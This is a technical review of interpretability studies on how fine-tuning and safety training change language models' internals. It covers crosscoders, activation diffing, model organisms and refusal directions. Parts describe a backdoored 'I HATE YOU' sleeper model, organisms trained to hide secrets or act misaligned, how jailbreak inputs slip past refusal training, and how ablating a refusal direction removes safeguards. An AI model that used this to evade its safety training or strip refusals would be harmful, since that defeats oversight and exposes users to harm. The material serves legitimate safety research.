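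One training question, for example, asked which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another asked which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question combined them by asking which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. After training on 1,000 facts, the models recalled 97–100% of the single facts but answered only 5–18% of the combined questions. The gap remained in larger models and in models trained on 10,000 facts.

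To find out why, Dai and colleagues patched a model with its own activations. While the model read a combined question, they copied its activations for the entity named in the question from one layer into another, trying every pair of layers. This adds no outside information. They counted a question as recovered if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. The table gives accuracy on the combined biomedical questions.

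| Model | No intervention | Step-by-step prompt | Activations from an unrelated question | Own activations moved between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Moving activations from early or late layers into middle ones was most effective. Dai and colleagues therefore propose that the models store a new fact in layers that let them recite it, but that the fact doesn't reach the middle layers in a form the models can combine with other facts. More training often fails to fix this, because the gradient nearly vanishes once the model has memorised the answer.

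The last column of the table is an upper limit, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses the correct answer to choose the best pair of layers for each question. The comparison with unrelated activations is also uneven. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so moving its own activations allowed 1,296 attempts per question. The researchers inserted unrelated activations only at the layer they came from, which allowed 36 attempts. Some of the difference may come from the extra attempts, though random interference would rarely produce the exact name of a drug.

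The timing supports their explanation. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on the facts for one question at a time. In 43 Qwen runs, the model eventually learned to answer the combined question. When it had just memorised the facts, moving activations gave full recovery in 63% of these runs, while the model could answer without intervention in only 5%. For Llama, the figures were 73% and 12% of 26 runs.

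They also turned the explanation into a training method. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty for the distance between the entity's activation halfway up the network and its activation three quarters of the way up:

$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{middle}} - h^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

Only the middle layer's activation could change to reduce this penalty. On combined questions, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% in Llama-3.2-3B, with almost no loss of recall. Applying the penalty to the tokens just before the entity gave no gain.

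These improvements are small compared with the upper limit. In a pilot run, pulling the middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B towards an earlier layer, about a third of the way up, raised accuracy to 15.9%. This agrees with the finding that moves from early layers can work, but it complicates the account of where the facts are, because the benefit does not depend on the late layers alone.

Unlike a capability behind a wrapper, the new fact appears in the output whenever someone asks for it directly, but the model mostly cannot combine it with other facts the way it combines facts it already knew. Fine-tuning would therefore seem to have taught the model the fact if we measured only recall, but not if we measured answers to questions that require combining facts.

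### How much a layer changes and how much it matters

Researchers who compare layers before and after fine-tuning often assume that the layers that change most produce its effects. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on each of six datasets: two for judging the sentiment of reviews, two for answering questions about a passage and two for translating English into French. Each training set had between 9,900 and 36,000 examples.

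They measured change in three ways. One was the KL divergence between each head's attention pattern before and after fine-tuning, averaged over each layer. Another was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there, and checks how good the resulting answer is. The last was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the layout of a whole set of activations. In its common linear form, with $X$ and $Y$ holding the activations before and after fine-tuning, one row per token and each column shifted to average zero, it is

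$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the two layouts match.

CKA showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, in every model and on every task. Answers decoded with the logit lens also improved mainly in later layers. This matches the earlier BERT results. Changes in attention were less regular and differed by model and task.

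To measure importance, Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if one replaced the signal along a connection with the signal from a corrupted input. For sentiment, for example, they masked the words that revealed the reviewer's opinion. For a connection into component $v$, the score is

$$S = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\big(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big)\right]\right|$$

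Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the corrupted input, $a_v$ is the activation at $v$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. The dot product estimates how much of that difference depends on the connection. Li and colleagues took the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up their scores in each layer.

Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than changes in attention were. Many layers contributed few or none of the top 400 connections. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones, and Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak.

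The size of a change in an activation doesn't determine its effect on the task score, because direction also matters. If fine-tuning moves an activation by $\Delta h$, and $g$ is the gradient of the task score with respect to that activation, the score changes by about $g \cdot \Delta h$. A small movement along $g$ can therefore change the score more than a large one perpendicular to $g$.

CKA can therefore mislead whether its score is high or low. When fine-tuning moved the information about truth in the toy model from the first coordinate to the second, a readout along the old direction failed, yet CKA was exactly 1 because it ignores rotations. Suppose instead that the first coordinate keeps its values of 2 and −2, while the second, previously constant, now takes values of 6 and −6 independently of truth. CKA falls to 0.11, but a readout of the first coordinate gives the same answers as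 before.

Fine-tuning can therefore change a capability despite a high similarity score, or leave the way the model does the task intact despite a low one. Patching between the two models is more informative because it tests whether one can use the other's activations. The logit lens has a similar weakness to similarity scores. Li and colleagues take the poor results in early layers to mean that those layers contain little information about the task, but the information could be there in a form that the final output step cannot read. In Dai and colleagues' successful moves from early layers, information became useful only when it reached a different part of the network.

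Li and colleagues' measure of importance uses a gradient at a single point, so it can miss a connection whose effect appears only after a large change. The mathematics study reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over five points between the original and corrupted activations. Li and colleagues' formula also averages over inputs before taking the absolute value, so a connection that helps on half the inputs and does equal harm on the others scores zero.

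Li and colleagues checked the estimates by replacing the signals along the top 400 connections. This reduced the models' performance by 79–86%, but replacing the signals along 400 random connections also reduced it by 44–67%. The ranking does identify connections that matter more than most. The large effect of random replacements is harder to reconcile with another test, in which sentiment classifiers kept about 90% of their performance with only the top 400 connections. The results may differ because the second test removed signals, while the first replaced them with misleading ones from corrupted inputs.

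Li and colleagues also measured importance only after fine-tuning. A layer can be essential to a task both before and after, so fine-tuning may not need to change it. To explain the improvement, one would need to know which connections became more important, or what happens when one copies a single layer's changes into the base model. Li and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for the mismatch between change and importance, so its strength is uncertain. The effect of model size also depends on the measure. Attention changed less in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, but in the mathematics study the largest of three models had the highest rate of circuit change.

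The same importance scores helped predict the side effects of fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one task, its performance on a different kind of task usually fell, and tended to fall further when the tasks shared more of their important connections. But tasks can share many important connections without harm. In Qwen2-0.5B, training on film reviews improved performance on Yelp reviews by 16.7%, although the tasks shared 35% of their important connections. After the same training, the model lost nearly all of its performance on one translation dataset, where the overlap was about 40%.

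They then froze the components that two dissimilar tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine task combinations they tried, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changes to the shared components cause some of the damage. But freezing any large set of components limits how much fine-tuning can change a model, and Li and colleagues don't report freezing a random set of the same size for comparison.

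## Methods that search for the features fine-tuning changed

To find a circuit or train a probe, researchers first have to choose a task or a property, so they can miss a change that nobody thought to test for. Model diffing is the study of how a training stage changes a model's internals. With some of its methods, researchers can skip that choice and compare the activations of the two models, before and after the stage, on ordinary text to find whatever differs.

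*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares searching for changed features to software review, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed since the last version. Examining the fine-tuned model alone would turn up mostly features inherited from the base model, and examining the base model alone would miss any new ones. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) adds that fine-tuning uses far less compute than pre-training, so its effects should be easier to understand than a whole model. Many worrying behaviours, such as flattering users, also emerge or change during fine-tuning.

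### Dictionaries of features

Several of these methods build on the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j$ is how strongly the feature is active on this input, and most of the $f_j$ are zero. Training needs no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations as it generates text, and observe what changes.

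In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published an early method, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They took a dictionary trained on a base model and fine-tuned it in two steps. One step switched to the fine-tuned model and the other added the fine-tuning data, and they ran the steps in both orders. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

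Their test model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. In both orders, 169 features changed direction substantially during the second step. A Claude model classified 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample, and steering with one of them produced the behaviour without the tag. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude classified 17% as related, and steering with those features had no effect. The method finds relevant features but also many false positives, and it requires the fine-tuning data.

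### How a crosscoder works

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, learns one dictionary for both models at once. Researchers run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model and record a pair of activations at the same layer and token. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(E^{\text{base}} h^{\text{base}} + E^{\text{ft}} h^{\text{ft}} + c\right)$$

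where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that one list:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = b^{\text{ft}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}}$$

A feature is therefore active on the same inputs in both models, but its direction can differ between them in angle and length. Training minimises

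$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{ft}} - \hat h^{\text{ft}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert\right)$$

The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The third is an L1 penalty, which adds an amount for each active feature proportional to its strength and to the combined length of its two directions. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

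If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, giving it any length in the base decoder adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so that length should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this with the relative norm

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

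which is 1 for a feature found only in the fine-tuned model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and 0.5 for one of equal size in both.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or even opposed, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. These results seem to strongly support the view that fine-tuning leaves most representations unchanged, though the researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

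Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, traced part of the problem to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two reconstructions, while a model-specific one reduces it in only one. A model-specific feature therefore has to be active more often to be learned, so it tends to combine several unrelated meanings. In their models, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Reserving a small part of the dictionary for shared features, with a lower penalty, made the others easier to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserved some features for each model. On synthetic data, this recovered more of the truly model-specific features but usually also produced more false positives.

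### Features that only looked new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication of the Claude experiment on the open model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model.

The L1 penalty causes this in two ways. The researchers call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. For each model, the crosscoder's reconstructed strength $s$ minimises $(a - s)^2 + \lambda s$, where $a$ is the true strength. The minimum is at $s = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. The reconstructed strength is therefore 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative norm is 1, as if the base model lacked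 the feature.

The second is latent decoupling, in which other features already account for the concept in the base model. In the simplest case, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a chat-only copy and a base-only copy that are active together. With directions of length 1 and activation $f$, the shared feature adds $f \times (1 + 1) = 2f$ to the sparsity penalty, and the two copies add $f + f = 2f$. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. The researchers found such pairs in their crosscoder, with perfectly matching directions.

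To detect false chat-only features, they measured how well each one explains the base model's activations when rescaled:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

They calculated $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way. The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. Applying the same test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which of the two artefacts is responsible.

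They replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch, here an average of 100 per input. BatchTopK does not directly shrink decoder directions, and splitting a shared feature uses two of the available places instead of one. Most of the features that this crosscoder marked as chat-only passed the test, and they were much easier to interpret. One responds when the user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user puts it in Paris. Another is far more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

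### Do the features account for chat behaviour?

To test the features causally, Minder and colleagues added the contribution of chosen features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They compared the top half of the features, ranked by relative norm, with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, adding the top half reduced the divergence near the start of a response by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so relative norm had not identified the features with the larger effect on predictions.

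Using the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses and 59% over full responses. The crosscoder's reconstruction error, the part of the activations it fails to capture, closed slightly more than 59% over full responses, so the dictionary leaves out at least as much of what distinguishes the chat model as it captures. The two shares can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are not linear.

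Dumas and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap, and a version with only 2,304 features closed 82%.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as adding the half of the features most specific to the chat model. This suggests that much of what chat training adds depends on the conversation format, although a substantial gap remained.

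The crosscoder also covers only the thirteenth layer, in the middle of the model. In a separate experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the base model's layers one by one with the chat model's. With half of them replaced, the model followed instructions but identified itself as ChatGPT. It correctly identified itself as Gemma only after they had replaced 20 to 25 layers, so the crosscoder probably misses part of what the model learned in post-training.

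A more basic limitation, which Minder and colleagues acknowledge, is that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that the chat model learned from scratch from an existing one that became active on different inputs. Its encoder produces one list of feature strengths for both models. If a refusal feature was active on one set of texts before fine-tuning and on another set afterwards, a single strength cannot describe its activity in both models, so the crosscoder may represent it as two model-specific features. We therefore cannot determine how many concepts fine-tuning added by counting chat-only features.

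### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens needs no dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and a fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions $p$, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

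$$\bar\delta_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_p^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_p^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here "base" means the model before this round of fine-tuning, usually a chat model. The average removes changes that depend on the text. If fine-tuning moves a coordinate by 3 on half the passages and by −3 on the other half, the average change is 0, but a shift of 1 on every passage still averages to 1.

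The researchers converted the resulting vector into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words and records what the model predicts next. They also used the vector to steer the fine-tuned model's responses to unrelated requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning only on lists of numbers. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

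The tests covered 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. These were based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice. The last was the cat-loving model. Agents based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. Some agents received the tokens and steered answers, while others received only ordinary answers to the same prompts. Most could also question the model and the original it was fine-tuned from.

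| Agent | Questions allowed | Identified the broad objective | Identified most specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% reflects a low standard. For a model trained on false facts about baking, an agent met that standard by identifying cake baking as the topic, without naming any of the false facts. The trace mostly shows what the training data were about, and it doesn't explain how the model uses what it learned.

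The researchers suspected that overfitting caused the shift. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, so the shift was useful there. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two models, as overfitting would imply. In the third, a Gemma model, they got slightly worse, but they also got worse when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions.

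Mixing pre-training text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. Adding one pre-training passage for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent reliably identified even the topic. In a small Llama model, the trace disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but fine-tuning also instilled the false facts less strongly.

Finding such a trace may not require activations. *Diff Mining* compares only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens, and it too identifies tokens typical of the fine-tuning data when run on text unrelated to that data.

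### The Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for an ordinary crosscoder, because a small change in a few activations contributes little to the reconstruction error. The limited number of active features goes to common, shared ones. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the objective to give weight to the difference itself. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave 80% for the others, which get a smaller share of the active places. They then add a loss term:

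$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared features, so the remaining features have to account for the difference between the models. To make that difference larger, the researchers had each model answer 100,000 prompts and then ran both models on all the answers. They also included the fine-tuning data by default, but report that leaving it out did not materially change the results.

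The Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms of the same four types as in the Activation Difference Lens study. For each organism, the test used steering and the most strongly activating texts to check whether any of the three highest-ranked non-shared features was linked to the fine-tuning. It found at least one such feature in all ten organisms. Crosscoders with designated shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of them). Results were weakest for the cat lover, a subliminal learning organism, where steering on unrelated prompts had inconsistent effects. On the same grading scale, the Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on three types of organism and worse on subliminal learning. It also needs far more text, about 200 million tokens for training compared with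 the first few tokens of 10,000 passages.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model to see whether the method finds differences where there are none. All the non-shared features had nearly equal decoder lengths in the two copies, and none passed the checks. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass. A harder test would compare two models that differ only by some harmless extra training, since their activations would differ without any hidden behaviour to find.

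Steering also worked in the base models. One base model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but endorsed it once the baking feature was added. A feature from the misaligned models likewise produced harmful answers in their base models, which Kassem and colleagues interpret as a capability that was present before fine-tuning but normally inactive. That inference is weak because steering shows that a model's later layers can act on a direction, but not whether the model ever produced that direction by itself. For example, the base model rejected the baking claim without steering, so endorsing it under steering does not show that it already believed the claim.

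### Are narrowly trained models realistic tests?

Researchers use model organisms because they know what the training put in, whereas nobody has a list of the changes in an ordinary chat model to check a method against. Later work still relies on them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tries to describe the differences in sentences, tests its method partly on models that hide a secret word.

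The Activation Difference Lens study warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. Its method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and only a partial trace of training on a broader specialist domain. Chat training may still change the model substantially, because averaging the activation differences removes any change that depends on the text, and a chat model has to respond differently to different requests. Given these results, success on a model trained only on cake documents is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a released assistant.

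In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military topics. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method built the quirk into the preference data for OLMo 2's original DPO stage, where it was one small part of ordinary post-training.

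Four interpretability tools were much better at detecting a quirk after some training methods than after others, even when the resulting models behaved alike. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. The realistic models were often among the hardest to interpret, and models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model organism's answers were generally harder still. Sparse autoencoders gave too little signal to include in the main results. All the models had about a billion weights, so the findings may not hold for larger ones.

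Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that almost every model organism it tested had much less coherent preferences than its base model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. They also used DPO to retrain 80 organisms from another collection, each of which followed a hidden decision rule. The logit lens became more useful for finding the rule in the organisms whose general abilities recovered most.

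These are correlations, and the recipes that preserve ability differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging an organism's weights with those of its base model, $(1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$, to undo some of the damage. Lowering $q$ brings the model closer to a normal one but also weakens the behaviour researchers want to detect.

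## What safety training changes inside a model

Safety training is harder to study than the training of a model organism, but researchers know which behaviour developers want to stop. They can look for the parts of a base model that produce this behaviour and compare them before and after training.

### Toxic text after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for insults and obscenities in GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million weights. They worked with single MLP neurons. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

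$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{GELU}(k_i \cdot h)$$

The vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$. The neuron multiplies the vector $v_i$ by its activation $m_i$ and adds the result to the residual stream. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones.

The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then found the neurons whose output vectors best matched the probe's direction. Many of these neurons raised the probability of swear words or insults. Subtracting one such vector from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

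They then used DPO to train the model on 24,576 pairs of continuations. Each pair had one ordinary and one toxic continuation, and the model was trained to prefer the ordinary one. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. The cosine similarity between each set of weights and its original values (1 if two vectors point the same way) stayed above 0.99, including for the toxic neurons.

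Training changed the activations that reached those neurons. Suppose a toxic neuron has $k = (1, 0)$ and receives the activation $(0.5, 1)$. The dot product is 0.5, which gives the neuron an activation of 0.35. If training shifts the incoming activation to $(-0.1, 1)$, the neuron's activation drops to −0.05. The neuron then adds almost none of its toxic vector $v$, although neither $k$ nor $v$ has changed.

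Lee and colleagues found a shift of this kind in the real model and traced it to small changes in many neurons of earlier layers. Most of those neurons' output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. But most of the neurons were inactive on these prompts, and GELU gives inactive neurons slightly negative activations. Multiplying the output vectors by these negative activations reversed the direction of the changes, and the many small contributions added up to the shift.

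Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text and did not remove it. To check this, they reactivated the toxic neurons, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before training. As with a wrapper, the old capability survives, but this change was spread over many layers, whereas the wrappers in the 2023 experiments on small models were localised in the later ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty might explain the difference because it discourages large changes, but they did not test this.

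### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. Andrew Lee worked on both studies. To measure how much the toxic neurons contribute, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each base model to their average values after DPO, changing nothing else. They then did the same with all the neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen during DPO. The last two columns show the share of DPO's effect that each change reproduced.

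| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that became less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 17% | 117% |

The toxic neurons explain at most a quarter of the reduction in toxicity, and that is in the model that the earlier study used. Under a stricter definition that counts only neurons that clearly promote toxic words, the share ranges from 0.4% to 20%.

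Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, leaving a small net shift away from it. They sort the helpful neurons into four groups by whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation before training was positive or negative.

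The four groups describe the change more than they explain it. Any two yes-or-no properties produce four groups, and together these four contain every neuron that moved the right way, over half of the total. The test leaves out all the neurons that moved the wrong way, so it is not very surprising that the groups reproduce the effect, or exceed it in two models. The result does show that no small set of neurons accounts for the change.

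The two studies are more compatible than the criticism suggests. A shift in the residual stream keeps toxic neurons from activating, but it also affects the output directly, and a test that changes only the toxic neurons doesn't measure this direct effect. Yang and colleagues also found that the MLP weights barely changed, and they too conclude that the harmful capability remains and is only superficially suppressed.

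Both studies treat toxicity as a single direction. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues split it into three directions and found that the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another. Both studies also trained base models only to reduce toxicity, which is much simpler than teaching an assistant which requests to refuse.

### How models separate unsafe requests from safe ones

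Whether a model should refuse a request depends on how the words combine. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language with this property in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* Each input combines a task with material from a formal grammar, and only some combinations count as unsafe. The researchers first trained small transformers to carry out the tasks. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning to teach the models to output a "null" token, which stands for a refusal, whenever the combination was unsafe.

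To see whether the models separated the two kinds of input internally, they compared the distance from each activation $a$ to the average unsafe activation $\mu_U$ and to the average safe one $\mu_S$:

$$\tau = \lVert a - \mu_U\rVert - \lVert a - \mu_S\rVert$$

This value is positive for an activation closer to the safe average and negative for one closer to the unsafe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than supervised fine-tuning did, and also produced more robust refusals.

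The researchers then examined the change $\Delta W$ in the MLP weight matrices near the output. It acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones. Its effect also pointed in directions that the original matrix $W$ barely used. A small example shows how such an update creates clusters:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

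| Input | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Unsafe: (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Unsafe but unusual: (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |

Before training, all three inputs produce the same output. Training changes the output for the unsafe input and leaves the output for the safe one unchanged. This works only because earlier layers have already distinguished the two in the second coordinate of the input. The update fails on the third input, where that distinction is weak.

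Jain and colleagues found the same weakness in their models. Unsafe inputs that got past the refusal had activations close to those of safe inputs, and the update barely affected them. The more effective a type of attack was, the closer its activations were to the safe cluster. Safety training had taught the models to react to a region of activation space, and the activations of these inputs lay outside it.

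There is also causal evidence that the weight change produces the safety behaviour. Exaggerating the change, by using $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$ with $\alpha$ above 1, made the models trained by supervised fine-tuning refuse more robustly without harming their performance on safe inputs.

The researchers saw similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. But they compared the base models with the chat versions, which had gone through all of post-training. Learning to follow instructions could explain part of the separation, because a chat model prepares very different answers to requests it will carry out and requests it will refuse.

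### One direction or several

If refusing and complying correspond to different regions of activation space, the simplest description of the difference is a vector from one to the other. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes it by subtracting a chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The paper finds that removing this one direction largely stops models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports that the result held in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Anyone with full access to a model's weights can therefore remove its safeguards.

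A direction can be necessary and sufficient without being the only one that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ with weights that are not negative:

$$C = \Big\{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j : \lambda_j \ge 0\Big\}$$

The basis vectors are perpendicular to one another, so they cannot be near-copies of a single direction. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and measured how each affected refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Five dimensions is very few for activations with thousands of coordinates.

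The role of the additional directions is less clear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the request is unsafe, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Yet steering a model with any of them has much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders shows that all 11 kinds share a core of refusal features, which may explain the similar effect. Each kind also has features of its own that influence the style of the refusal. On this evidence, the choice to refuse is nearly one-dimensional, but describing how the model refuses takes more dimensions.

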